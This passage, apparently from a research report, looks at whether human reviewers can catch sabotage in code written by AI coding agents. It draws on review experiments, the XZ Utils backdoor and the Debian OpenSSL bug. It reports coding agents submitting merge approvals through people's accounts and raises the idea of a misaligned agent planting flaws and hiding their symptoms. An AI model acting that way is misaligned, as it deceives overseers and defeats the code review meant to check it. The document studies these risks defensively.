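More frequent review may also be shallower. Agarwal's team cites another GitHub study, which found that individual reviewers approved more of agents' changes and commented less over time. An approval also does not always show that a person made the decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) found that 71 of 263 merges (27%) at one financial software startup in October 2026 rested only on an approval that a coding agent had submitted through a person's account.

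Public repositories may not resemble the companies in the interview study, where people described changes too large to read. On balance, the records support the claim that much agent-written code gets little independent human scrutiny, but they don't show that it gets much less than human-written code in the same projects.

### The objection that nobody ever understood the whole system

Large systems have always been too big for one person to understand. Storey accepts this, citing a 1988 field study, and points out that developers have long copied code and used libraries that they didn't fully grasp. But Storey thinks cognitive debt can now grow faster and is harder to notice.

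The interviews support the point about speed, but another difference seems more important for detecting sabotage. Code written by an agent may never have had an author who understood it. One interviewee described having to ask a developer why some code was the way it was, because no document gave the reason. When an agent wrote the code, there may be nobody to ask. A team can save the record of the agent's session, but someone still has to read it.

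Maintainers have faced this problem before, because companies have run old software for decades after its authors left. Those systems reached that state only after years of staff turnover, but new code can now start out in it, and a whole codebase can do so at once.

Some practitioners think it is fine to lose track of code written by agents. One interviewee compared agents with compilers, saying that programmers once distrusted compilers and checked the machine code they produced, but most later stopped. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a compiler translates by fixed rules from source code that people can still read, while an agent has to guess at whatever its instructions left open. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) makes the narrower claim that if code only fetches data from a database and passes it on in a standard format, a developer can try it, guess how it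 works and glance at the code to be sure. That is sensible advice about ordinary bugs, but for sabotage, what the code has access to matters more than how simple it looks.

### Practices meant to preserve understanding

In a follow-up post, Storey (2026) left open what good teams will do to adapt. Practitioners already recommend many remedies, most of which predate coding agents.

One safeguard is to require developers to understand a change before it is merged. They have to explain what it does, how it could fail and why they chose this approach. One practitioner has the agent quiz the developer and block the change until they can explain it. Ordinary review often doesn't require this much explanation. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* cites a study in which 42% of review comments made suggestions without explaining them. Asking for reasons could make sabotage harder, since the developer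 would need a believable purpose for every part of the change. But a saboteur can prepare these reasons in advance, and an agent can produce a confident explanation of anything.

Smaller changes make it practical to ask such questions. One writer never generates more code than they can review in one sitting. This gives up some of the speed that agents offer, so teams are likely to drop this rule first when a deadline approaches. Interviewees also suggested coping with the volume by using summaries of what a change means. After using a language model to help analyze thousands of blog posts and forum threads, Agarwal's team was less hopeful about high-level review. Their theory, which they have not tested, predicts that reviewers who concentrate on a change's purpose and overall design will lose understanding of the details even if they pay close attention. This is a serious concern for detecting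 sabotage, because a planted flaw may be only a line or two long.

Teams can also record their decisions in architecture decision records, which are short documents that state what a team decided, why, and what it rejected. Storey advises writing down the reasons when the decision is made, since they may be impossible to recover later. Some teams also turn their conventions and past mistakes into files for their agents to consult. In the survey of agent builders, 83.8% of respondents rated this practice effective, the highest figure in the study. However, they were rating how well it helps agents do their work, and people may never open the files.

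Shared conventions may help people too. In the Bangladeshi study, developers tended to understand code better when they had written it themselves or when their team had common conventions, and seniority made little difference. Someone who knows their team's usual way of doing something can notice a departure from it even in a file they have never seen.

Other practices try to rebuild understanding after a team has lost it. Developers can hold walkthroughs to explain code they didn't write, or retype a generated algorithm together and discuss it. Willison suggests having AI build interactive explanations. Storey is warier of automatic documentation, because it can make a team appear to understand its code and make the loss of understanding harder to see.

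Nearly all the support for these remedies is opinion. A team could get better evidence from an audit that one practitioner proposes. Every three months, the team would find which of its most frequently changed files AI wrote and test whether two engineers can explain each one. The review advises against using such scores to judge individuals, who might then hide what they don't know.

### A map of the code beside the chat

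One remedy has been tested in a controlled experiment. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents a programming tool that shows a map of the project next to the chat with a coding agent. Each box on the map stands for something the software does, and labeled arrows show how the boxes work together. The map updates as the agent works and highlights the parts the agent has changed. Users can click on a part for details or request a change to it.

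Sixteen developers took part, eight with the map and eight with only the chat. They gave the agent three tasks on an existing text-formatting program, with 15 minutes for each task. Each task built on the last. Then they answered questions about how the program worked, worth 23 points in total. They could still look at the code and the map, but could not give the agent new instructions.

| Median result | With map | Chat only |
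|---|---|---|
| Features they had just added (out of 16) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| A feature they had not changed (out of 5) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| How parts relate to each other (out of 18) | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Exact location of code (out of 5) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Extra time on later tasks, compared with the first | 0.4 min | 4.5 min |
| Trust in the agent (4 to 20) | 17 | 18 |

The third and fourth rows divide the same 23 points differently. The map made almost no difference to the main measure, how well participants understood the features they had just added. Those who had the map seemed to learn more about how the parts fit together and less about where to find them. That could be worthwhile, since anyone can search for a location. But with eight people in each group, all the differences in comprehension could be due to chance. Developers with only the chat slowed down as the project grew, while those with the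 map did not, and this difference is statistically clearer. Chou and colleagues had not planned that comparison, and they call for a study to repeat it.

The low scores in both groups are more striking than the gap between them. All 48 attempts passed every test, yet the typical participant earned little more than a third of the points for explaining the features they had just added, with the code still open. A Claude model graded the answers, and no human checked its grades. The study directly measured what practitioners describe, working code that its developers can't explain, although in a laboratory with strict time limits.

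The map did not make people check the agent's work either. All eight participants who had it admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them, though none would have let the agent change their own projects unconditionally. Participants in both groups described pasting the task description straight into the chat. Chou and colleagues conclude that their tasks were too easy to delegate. A tool for understanding a system has little chance to help if developers can finish the work without understanding it.

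## Experiments on whether code reviewers notice security flaws

A decline in reviewers' ability to catch sabotage matters only if they could catch it before. Before coding agents wrote much code, researchers ran several experiments on how well developers spot security flaws, and the results give a baseline for judging any decline.

### How often reviewers found known flaws

In a 2013 experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application for security problems. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, and no developer found all seven. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so they may have differed partly in how readily they reported something as a vulnerability.

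These developers knew that the task was about security, but the reviewers tested in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) did not. The 146 participants, most with at least three years of professional experience, reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a Java program for managing employees' vacations. Each participant saw one of two flaws, both caused by accepting a user's input without checking it. One flaw put the input straight into a database query, which allows SQL injection, a textbook attack in which a user types in database commands. The other accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense, which could benefit the user.

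After the review, the researchers told participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and let anyone who had missed it look again. Another 20 people then found it, but 60 (41%) never did.

Some of those 20 might have succeeded only because they read the code twice. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 150 participants to different instructions. Everyone reviewed a 160-line change that let users register for an online service. It had two flaws: a database error could send a user's password and email address to a log file, and the program protected stored passwords with MD5, a method long known to be weak. Of the participants, 33 got no special instructions, 41 were told that the researchers were interested in security issues, and 76 got the same security instructions plus a checklist.

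| Flaw | Found without a security prompt | Found with one |
|---|---|---|
| Input placed in a database query | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Negative number accepted | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Password written to a log | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Weak password protection | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

In the first two rows, the right-hand column counts everyone who had found the flaw by the end of the second reading. The last two rows compare separate groups and leave out the people with checklists. (The text of the 2021 paper gives 18% for the negative number, but its own table shows 14 out of 66.)

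The 2022 paper reports that people with security instructions were "eight times more likely" to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. 84 of the 117 people with instructions (72%) found at least one flaw, compared with 8 of the 33 without (24%), so the instructions made success about three times as likely. The checklist added no measurable benefit, even when the researchers cut it to seven items relevant to the code change.

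At these rates, two reviewers working under SLSA's two-person rule would still miss most flaws. If each had an independent 21% chance of finding a flaw, at least one would find it about 38% of the time. If each had a 3% chance, that would fall to 6%. Real pairs would probably do worse, because a flaw that one reviewer misses is likely to be hard for the other to see too.

More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate in the 2013 experiment, and years of experience did not significantly predict success in the 2021 or 2022 experiments. In 2021, participants did better if they often reviewed code or said they thought about vulnerabilities while writing code. In 2022, frequent reviewing was not linked to success, and thinking about vulnerabilities was linked to it for only one of the two flaws. That second link is still a little worrying, because developers may lose the habit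 if agents do most of the coding.

### What reviewers look for instead

Many people who missed a flaw had been looking for something else. Participants without security instructions most often said they missed the logged password because they had focused on other aspects of the code. Most of those who found the SQL injection only after the warning said they had needed a reminder to think about security. They already knew what the flaw looked like. One had been "looking mainly for good programming practices".

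However, telling reviewers to look for security flaws doesn't give them the knowledge to recognize one. Lack of knowledge was the most common reason reviewers missed the weak password protection, whether or not they had received security instructions. The only person who found the logged password without a prompt worked at a bank that sent its staff warnings about this mistake.

Reviewers' priorities in ordinary work are similar. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which 77% of the issues reviewers found concerned how easy the code would be to maintain, including problems with its documentation, and only 23% concerned what the code did. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites another in which 15% of the changes that resulted from review affected the program's function. Braz and colleagues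 cite research on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, in which only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws.

Few changes contain a security flaw, so that last figure doesn't prove that reviewers neglect security. Reviewers do catch some flaws. Researchers studying Google's Chromium OS collected 516 reviews that had identified a security defect and 374 that had missed one. They selected these reviews to compare the two groups, so the numbers don't give a detection rate.

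Developers also use review to share knowledge and keep the team aware of what is changing. Even a review that finds nothing wrong may therefore help someone recognize a strange change later.

It seems worthwhile for organizations to tell every reviewer to look for security problems, but the experiments tested one instruction on one change that contained a flaw. Reviewers who see the same reminder on hundreds of harmless changes may stop paying attention to it.

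### Ordinary mistakes and deliberate concealment

As in the comprehension experiments, these flaws were ordinary mistakes that nobody had tried to hide, so the detection rates don't directly measure how often reviewers would notice deliberately hidden flaws.

The detection rates in these experiments are probably higher than the rates at which reviewers would catch deliberate sabotage. Reviewers did best on SQL injection, which many of them recognized from training or experience, and a saboteur would have good reason to avoid such a familiar flaw. The participants were also volunteers, and only 165 of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment completed it. Those who dropped out may have been less careful reviewers.

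The detection rates could be too low in one respect. Maintainers reviewing a colleague's change often know the surrounding system well, but the researchers wrote the code for the experiments so that no participant would already know it. The experiments therefore didn't compare people who understood a codebase with people who didn't, so they can't settle whether understanding helps reviewers notice sabotage.

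The participants' explanations suggest when knowing the codebase might help. Some people missed the weak password protection because they made wrong assumptions about the code. One thought another part of the software might set the hashing method. A maintainer who knew the codebase could have ruled that out, but would still have missed the flaw if they had never heard that MD5 was weak.

If reviewers find only 3% or 21% of a type of flaw when nobody prompts them, losing understanding of the code can't make routine review much worse at finding such flaws. It might do more damage to deliberate searches, for example when a team re-examines the work of someone it suspects. People found many more flaws when they were looking for them, and searching a large codebase also depends on knowing where to look.

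### Why AI-written code may be harder to review

Agents may also make the reviewer's job harder through automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. This bias can lead people to accept a bad suggestion (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because the system didn't point it out (an error of omission).

In May 2026, the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis made automation bias part of a broader argument in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026). He argues that people need to understand a system better when they work on it with AI than without it. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change probably won't work. But someone reviewing a generated change that has already passed its tests can approve it while wrongly believing they understand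 it.

People often think they understand how something works in far more detail than they do, a tendency Spinellis cites as the "illusion of explanatory depth". Psychologists first tested it by asking students to explain devices such as sewing machines and can openers. Spinellis expects it to apply to algorithms and software design too. He also thinks junior programmers are at particular risk, because people with little skill tend to overestimate their competence.

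His last point is that a language model's faulty code tends to look plausible, because the model generates text that is likely to follow what came before. Human programmers, by contrast, make mistakes for many reasons, such as a lapse of attention or a misunderstood requirement, and a reviewer who thinks differently may notice them.

The most convincing part of this argument is that no person has to understand a change written by an AI. Reviewers have always been able to approve a colleague's change without understanding it, but the colleague usually had to understand it to write it.

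The evidence on self-assessment is more mixed than Spinellis suggests, because participants in both Oertel's and Balepur's experiments had some sense of how well they understood their code.

Spinellis offers no measurements to show that reviewers miss more faults in AI-written code. To test this, researchers would have to compare how often reviewers find similar faults in human-written and AI-written code. Any difference may matter less for sabotage than for bugs, since a human saboteur would also try to make a harmful change look plausible.

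### How people treat code they believe AI wrote

Khojah and colleagues found that reviewers spent more time on code they thought AI had written, the opposite of what we would expect if they simply trusted AI too much. The researchers tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organizations as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the original code before ChatGPT existed, but the researchers labeled some passages as AI-generated and varied the labels between participants.

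Participants looked at the same code for longer when it had the label. On one 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. But their eyes moved across the code in steps of about the same length, which suggests that they weren't reading it more closely, although many had said that they reviewed labeled code more thoroughly. The researchers had put faults in the files but did not measure who found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

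Twelve of the 32 said they looked for different things in labeled code. Those who trusted AI more tended to expect fewer logic errors from it, so they paid more attention to style and consistency. This is a more selective form of automation bias, and it is dangerous because a backdoor is more likely to be in the logic than in the style. Other participants checked the code against the prompt that had supposedly produced it. This can show whether the code does what somebody asked for, but reviewers can easily overlook anything else it does.

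One participant assumed that a person who wrote strangely complex code probably had a reason for it, but was immediately suspicious of the same code from an AI. This attitude could help reviewers catch a misaligned model, but it would also lead them to give a human saboteur the benefit of the doubt.

Some people prefer code they believe a human wrote. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 79 students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for each of four real vulnerabilities. Language models had written all the fixes, but after each choice the researchers falsely told participants that a human had written one of the two. Participants switched to the other fix 17% of the time when told that AI had written their choice, and 6% when told that a person had.

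The students accounted for this difference. The professionals switched only two times out of 28 (7%) in either case, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect among them. All the fixes worked, so the experiment measured which fixes people preferred, not whether they could spot a bad one.

Participants' reasons for their original choices may be more relevant to sabotage. Students mentioned security in 49% of their explanations and professionals in 27%. Professionals more often said that a fix was easy to understand. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have taken security for granted because they knew the fixes had passed the relevant tests. If experienced reviewers generally do this, they may pay the least attention to security in changes that pass the tests, which is where a careful saboteur would put a flaw.

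### Reviewing with an AI's comments

Tufano and colleagues tested whether AI helps code reviewers find problems. Twenty-nine developers, all but one of them professionals, carried out 72 reviews of small programs to which the researchers had added 48 quality issues, including untidy code and logic errors. The developers did some reviews unaided and started others from a review by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4. For the rest, they started from comments that the researchers had written to cover every added issue and presented as an AI's work.

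Reviewers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT had raised and mostly focused on the places it had pointed to. They found a larger number of minor issues than they did unaided, but not a larger number of serious ones. Even when they were given the complete list of planted issues, they didn't save time, because they had to check each comment against the code.

Reviewers who concentrate on the places an AI points to could easily miss problems elsewhere. However, ChatGPT's help did not significantly reduce the number of serious issues that people found in this experiment. Nobody was trying to mislead the reviewers, and the risk may be greater when the AI review leaves out a planted flaw, perhaps because the same model wrote it.

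GPT-4 was also much weaker than the models of late 2026, which may find more serious flaws on their own. But *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026), a study of AI reviewers, still cites the same findings as a warning against trusting AI reviews too much.

Developers may nevertheless want the AI to go first. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried one tool that gave them a full AI review at the start and another that answered their questions. They generally preferred the first, though this depended on how well they knew the codebase and how serious the change was. As a compromise, reviewers could read the change and write down their own concerns before seeing the AI's comments, so that they have at least one chance to notice something the AI left out.

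## The XZ Utils backdoor and how it was found

Unlike the flaws in these review experiments, the backdoor placed in XZ Utils in early 2024 was deliberately hidden, and code review didn't catch it. XZ Utils is a small compression package found on nearly every Linux system. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, reported the backdoor on March 29, 2024, on oss-security, a public mailing list about security problems. In his message, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he wrote that he had found it after noticing "a few odd symptoms" over the previous weeks.

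### A compression library inside the login program

XZ Utils includes a library called liblzma, which other programs load to compress or unpack data. Lasse Collin designed its file format between 2005 and 2008 with help from others, and then maintained the software as what he called "an unpaid hobby project". Linux distributions such as Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora, which combine thousands of separate projects into an operating system, came to rely on it. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages use XZ Utils.

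The attacker's target was sshd, the program that handles remote logins on a server. The original version of sshd doesn't use liblzma, but several distributions had modified it to notify the system when it had started, and the library they used for this loaded liblzma. The compression library therefore ran inside sshd, where the backdoor let an attacker with the right key run any command on an affected server without logging in.

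### How the attacker became a maintainer

The software engineer Russ Cox reconstructed the takeover from emails and the code's history in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). An account called Jia Tan sent its first patch, which was harmless, in October 2021. A second patch a month later fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds. Other useful work followed, and *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts over 500 patches by Jia Tan across several projects.

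In April 2022, someone using the name Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin was too slow to accept Jia Tan's patches. In May, a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologized and said that he had too little time and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. The emails then became harsher. Kumar wrote that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that he hand over part of his work. By the end of June, Collin was describing Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

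The Intercept (2024) found that the people who complained seemed to have no online presence beyond these exchanges. Cox thinks they were probably fake accounts created to push Collin into giving up control. The pressure may well have contributed to the handover, but it wasn't the only reason. Collin had suggested a bigger role for Jia Tan before the harshest emails arrived, and Jia Tan had been helping him.

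Jia Tan could merge changes directly by the end of December 2022, 14 months after the first patch, and began publishing releases in March 2023. SLSA's two-person rule would have offered little protection, because one of the project's two maintainers was the attacker.

### What the public repository left out

Jia Tan added most of the backdoor to the repository on February 23, 2024, among test files that people can't read as source code. Version 5.6.0 came out the next day, and version 5.6.1, with an updated backdoor, on March 9. Jia Tan put the part that activated the backdoor only in the release archive, the bundle of source files that a project publishes for each version, so someone who read the entire repository would not have seen it. Collin's page about the incident, Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024), describes the files in the repository as harmless without that part.

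Distributions often build their packages from release archives, so they received both parts. They could have compared the archive with the repository, but XZ's archives normally contained many files that the repository did not. Freund told other PostgreSQL developers that packagers would probably have noticed the addition if the archive and repository had normally been identical. A reproducible build would not have exposed the backdoor if everyone had started from the same archive, because every build would have included it.

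Debian added version 5.6.0 to its "unstable" edition on February 26 and to its "testing" edition on March 5. Fedora's development edition also received the backdoor. These pre-release editions are mainly for people who help prepare the next stable release, and Freund wrote that few distributions had adopted the affected versions outside such editions. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) estimated that Debian and Red Hat would have included the backdoor within weeks. As late as March 28, Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to adopt version 5.6.1. Freund privately warned Debian the same day.

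### How Freund traced the symptoms

On The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024), Freund explained that he measured the half-second delay in logins only after other things had made him suspicious. People often say he noticed the delay first, and Adrian Mastronardi's book about the case, *Half a Second* (2026), introduces the discovery this way.

The first sign came in late February 2024, when some of PostgreSQL's automated tests started to fail. The tests used Valgrind, a tool that checks a running program for improper uses of memory. Freund looked into Valgrind's warning, but XZ's build process was too hard to understand in the time he had. He suppressed the warning and hoped the next version of XZ would fix it.

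Some weeks later, he was trying to measure a very small difference in PostgreSQL's speed and needed an otherwise idle computer. He noticed that sshd was using the processor in short bursts. Automated login attempts from the internet were reaching the machine no more often than usual, and they should have needed little processing because they were failing immediately on wrong usernames.

He then ran a profiler, which shows where a program spends its time. Much of the time was going to liblzma, but the profiler couldn't name the functions responsible, even though he had installed the information it needed. He wrote in a comment on LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024) that this reminded him of the Valgrind warning.

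Freund could now use the half-second delay to tell whether the backdoor was active, since a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the affected library and 0.3 seconds without it. This was useful because the backdoor switched itself off under some conditions, and rebuilding the library sometimes made it disappear. Several times he thought he had found an innocent explanation, and then found something else that didn't fit. One of the clearest signs was that the build process produced the same file more than once with different contents, when compilers normally give nearly identical results from the same source.

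Freund at first blamed Debian's packaging, because he couldn't reproduce the problem from XZ's repository. Then he found the missing part in XZ's release archives. He didn't report the bug to XZ, because one of the project's maintainers seemed to be involved. He alerted Debian and a private mailing list for distributions before telling the public.

### The engineers who fixed the warning

Other engineers had seen the same symptom weeks earlier. On March 4, Nathan Scott reported in *Invalid writes regression in liblzma.so* (2024), an entry in Fedora's bug tracker, that about 130 of another project's roughly 1,000 tests had begun to fail. Richard W.M. Jones, an engineer at Red Hat, couldn't reproduce the problem at first, but by that afternoon he had done so in a program that only loaded liblzma. The errors stopped when he turned off an optional feature of the library, and Scott soon confirmed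 that the tests were passing again.

Jones left the bug open because this was only a workaround. Fedora's developers also told Jia Tan about the errors, which helped Jia Tan hide the backdoor better. Jia Tan responded with a plausible but false fix, then updated the backdoor so that it no longer caused the errors. Jones accepted version 5.6.1 as the solution, and the bug was closed on March 9.

Mark Wielaard looked at the false fix the day after Freund's announcement. Although he knew by then that its author had planted a backdoor, he doubted that he would have found the change suspicious. In a message to Valgrind's mailing list (2024), he urged developers always to investigate such errors. Scott and Jones had done so, but they stopped once the errors went away, as Freund had in February when he suppressed the warning. In March, Freund kept going until he could explain what he was seeing.

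Jones wrote on Fedora's development list (2024) that days spent inspecting the release archive would very probably not have revealed the backdoor. His workaround had disabled it by chance, and Fedora 40 kept the workaround because the release was already in beta. Jones said Fedora 40 "got lucky". Fedora 41, then in development, switched to version 5.6.1 and re-enabled the feature that the workaround had turned off.

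Jia Tan had also been very insistent that Fedora should update. In another message (2024), Jones explained that this hadn't seemed strange because maintainers often encourage distributions to adopt their work, as he had done himself.

### Cleaning up after an unknown attacker

Debian withdrew the affected version on March 28 and later rebuilt the machines that build its packages. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an alert on March 29. GitHub disabled XZ's repositories, which briefly made it harder for outsiders to study what had happened, although Collin still had a copy on his own server.

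Collin then went through Jia Tan's changes one by one. In his review notes for Tukaani, he judged most of them sound, sometimes after corrections, and identified a small number as part of the backdoor or as other sabotage. He could also explain some changes that had made outsiders suspicious. For example, Jia Tan had put one change under Collin's name by agreement, because Collin had done much of the work. Collin published a clean release on May 29, two months after the disclosure.

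Lasse Collin's knowledge of the codebase clearly helped him separate the sabotage from two years of useful contributions, because he remembered what he and Jia Tan had discussed and why they had made particular changes.

Mastronardi wrote in July 2026 that the person or group behind Jia Tan "has never been identified". Copies of the backdoor are also still available. According to Wikipedia's *XZ Utils backdoor*, the security firm Binarly found in August 2025 that several Debian system images on Docker Hub, a site for sharing ready-made software environments, contained the backdoor. Debian's developers declined to remove the images, which they regarded as historical artifacts.

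Researchers are still proposing defenses based on the case. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* recommends review by several people, monitoring of contributors' behavior, and tests that run software in isolation to see what it does. Review by several people is difficult for a project that struggles to find even one maintainer. Unless the test environment closely resembled a real server, isolated tests might also have missed the backdoor, because it switched itself off in some environments.

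Warning signs in people's behavior may be easier to spot than those in code. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* examines the sustained pressure on Collin alongside the technical steps of the attack. Freund advises maintainers to be wary of anyone who pressures them to give up control. They can follow this advice without understanding any code. But honest users also send maintainers angry emails, so a system that flagged all such pressure would raise many false alarms.

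### Expertise or luck

People drew different lessons from the discovery. The hosts of the podcast Oxide and Friends (2024) credited Freund's "penchant for digging into the details", while Schneier on Security wrote that the world had been "really lucky". Freund also emphasized luck. He wrote on the day of the announcement that the discovery had "required a lot of coincidences", and later pointed out that "with the same set of skills, I didn't find it the first time".

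The facts support Freund on this. The backdoor happened to be slow and to cause memory errors, and a better one might have done neither. He happened to be running an affected edition of Debian while doing unusually sensitive measurements. He had turned off a processor feature that speeds up short bursts of work to make the measurements more consistent, and this also made the bursts from sshd last longer. He doubted that he would have solved the problem in March if the February warning hadn't already made him suspicious.

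Some of this luck may have come from other people's security work. Developers who knew nothing of the attack were already planning to stop the library used by sshd from loading liblzma, which sshd didn't need. That change would have defeated the attack. They mentioned the idea in late January and merged the change on March 5. Freund thinks the planned change may have led the attacker to release the backdoor before making it faster. This is a guess, but it fits the dates.

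Freund found the backdoor through expertise as well as luck. He knew how much work a failed login should take, what a profiler should show and how a compiler should behave. He credited his experience with operating systems, libraries and databases for his sense of how the parts fit together. Other people were using the affected versions of Debian, but none of them is known to have traced the slow logins to their source.

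The knowledge Freund used was different from knowledge of XZ's codebase. He maintained neither XZ nor sshd, and said he was "not a security researcher". Collin was the one who had a theory of XZ in Naur's sense, and he was still reviewing and correcting Jia Tan's work in early 2024. He didn't notice the backdoor, which is unsurprising because part of the backdoor was never in the repository.

But Collin also seems to have missed sabotage that was visible in the repository. A small, deliberate typo added on February 28 prevented XZ from using one of its security features. The records list Collin as the committer, and Cox thinks he probably overlooked the typo.

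The case is therefore weak evidence that maintainers who know their code well will notice sabotage when they read it, but better evidence that people who know how a system normally behaves can notice when something is wrong. Coding agents could erode knowledge of normal behavior too, if developers stop measuring and debugging the software they run.

One discovery also can't show how often such attacks succeed. Thomas Roccia, a Microsoft security researcher who appeared on the podcast with Freund, wondered how many similar backdoors nobody had found. Freund was more hopeful, saying developers had caught a few other attempts at an earlier stage and that perhaps ten projects could give an attacker this kind of access to so many machines.

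### If agents had investigated

An agent could have kept working in February when Freund ran out of time. A team could have had agents investigate every unexplained warning, including many that no engineer would spend a day on. If the discovery depended mostly on luck, investigating more anomalies would improve the odds of finding the next backdoor.

What an agent found would have depended largely on what the team asked for. If the team wanted only passing tests, Jones's workaround and Jia Tan's fix would both count as successes. The agent would have had to be told to find the cause of the errors, and it would have needed some way to recognize a false explanation. Freund's decisive clue was the bursts of activity from sshd, not a failed test. An agent asked to measure PostgreSQL's speed might have stopped sshd, recorded a clean result and never mentioned the bursts.

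The investigator's independence matters too. Freund had no connection to XZ and reported his findings outside the project, while Fedora's developers took theirs to the attacker. A team would repeat their mistake if it asked a misaligned agent to fix the symptoms of a flaw it had planted. Using many copies of one model wouldn't solve this, since the copies might all dismiss the same clue or share the same aims.

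*Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) offers some evidence that AI systems could recognize the backdoor. The researchers built liblzma from version 5.6.0 and from an earlier, clean version. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini summarize the differences between the two builds and judge whether they were malicious. Comparing builds can reveal code that isn't in the public repository.

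GPT-5 correctly identified the changes as malicious from either model's summaries. GPT-5 mini did so from GPT-5's summaries but judged the changes benign when it used its own. The backdoor was already famous by then, so the models may have learned about it in training. The researchers also knew which two versions to compare, whereas Freund first had to work out that liblzma was the problem.

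## Debian and Juniper: two weakened random number generators that went unnoticed for years

Freund found the XZ Utils backdoor by investigating the slow logins and memory errors it caused. A weakened random number generator may cause no symptoms, because the software stays fast, passes its tests and still encrypts everything. Debian shipped one by mistake from 2006 to 2008. In 2012, intruders planted another in the software of Juniper Networks, a maker of networking equipment, where it stayed for more than three years.

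### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

Encryption protects data from anyone who doesn't have the key, a long number that software picks at random. The encryption method is usually public, so the data is safe only if there are too many possible keys for an attacker to try.

Computers follow fixed rules and can't create randomness by calculation, so they collect small amounts of unpredictable data, such as the exact timing of signals from hardware, and mix it into a pool. A random number generator then stretches the contents of the pool into as many random-looking numbers as programs need. Cox (2008) points out in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* that a generator can't put out more entropy, the measure of how unpredictable data is, than it takes in. An attacker who can guess what went into the pool can run the same generator and get the same keys.

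### A repair that removed the wrong line

OpenSSL is an encryption library that many other programs use. In April 2006, a user asked Debian to fix warnings about OpenSSL's random number generator (*Bug#363516*, 2006). The warnings came from Valgrind, the memory-checking tool that later gave Freund his first clue. OpenSSL was reading memory before storing anything there, which is usually a mistake. Its developers had done this on purpose, hoping that whatever was left in the memory would add a little unpredictability. *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects* (Edge, 2008) notes that they hadn't documented it.

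Valgrind's warnings led to two identical lines of code in different functions. One mixed in leftover memory contents of doubtful value, and OpenSSL already had a setting that switched it off. The other mixed in all the data that programs supplied to the pool, including the unpredictable data from the operating system.

On May 1, the maintainer of Debian's package asked on OpenSSL's mailing list about removing both lines. The maintainer said the pool might receive less entropy, but admitted, "I have no idea what effect this really has on the RNG" (the random number generator). A few hours later, someone with an OpenSSL email address replied, "Not much. If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." Another subscriber agreed the next day, and the maintainer removed both lines.

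OpenSSL normally does not produce random numbers when its estimate of the entropy in the pool is too low. Debian's version discarded the data that programs supplied but still raised the estimate each time, so this safeguard never took effect.

Ben Laurie (2008), who belonged to the OpenSSL team, blamed Debian in *The perils of security tools*. Laurie wrote that if Debian had submitted the change, the team would have laughed and then explained why it was a terrible idea. Laurie's rule, "never fix a bug you don't understand", is good advice, but the maintainer had recognized the problem and asked the right people. Cox thinks the OpenSSL developers probably answered without looking at the code. The maintainer's message quoted the two lines but didn't name the functions they were in. One reader of Cox's post objected that approving a change for debugging is different from approving it for every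 user, and Cox agreed that the exchange could be read that way.

The mistake was hard to see even for people who knew it was there. Tim Hudson, who had handled vulnerability reports for RSA's security software, wrote in *The actual change* (2008) that he missed the problem when he first read the patch, after Debian had announced the flaw. Seeing it required reading the whole file. According to Cox, the user who reported the warnings had proposed a correct fix, but the maintainer rejected it because similar warnings came from other parts of the code.

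People who had what Naur calls the theory of OpenSSL could be reached with one email, but their knowledge didn't help because nobody applied it to the actual change.

### Only 32,767 keys

The only unpredictable input still going into the pool was the process ID, the number that the operating system gives each running program. Linux used 15-bit process IDs at the time, which allowed 2<sup>15</sup> − 1 = 32,767 values, since no ordinary program gets zero. On a given kind of computer, OpenSSL could therefore produce only 32,767 different login keys of each type and size, and an attacker could generate them all in advance and try them one by one. With 128 bits of real entropy, OpenSSL would have had about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> starting points.

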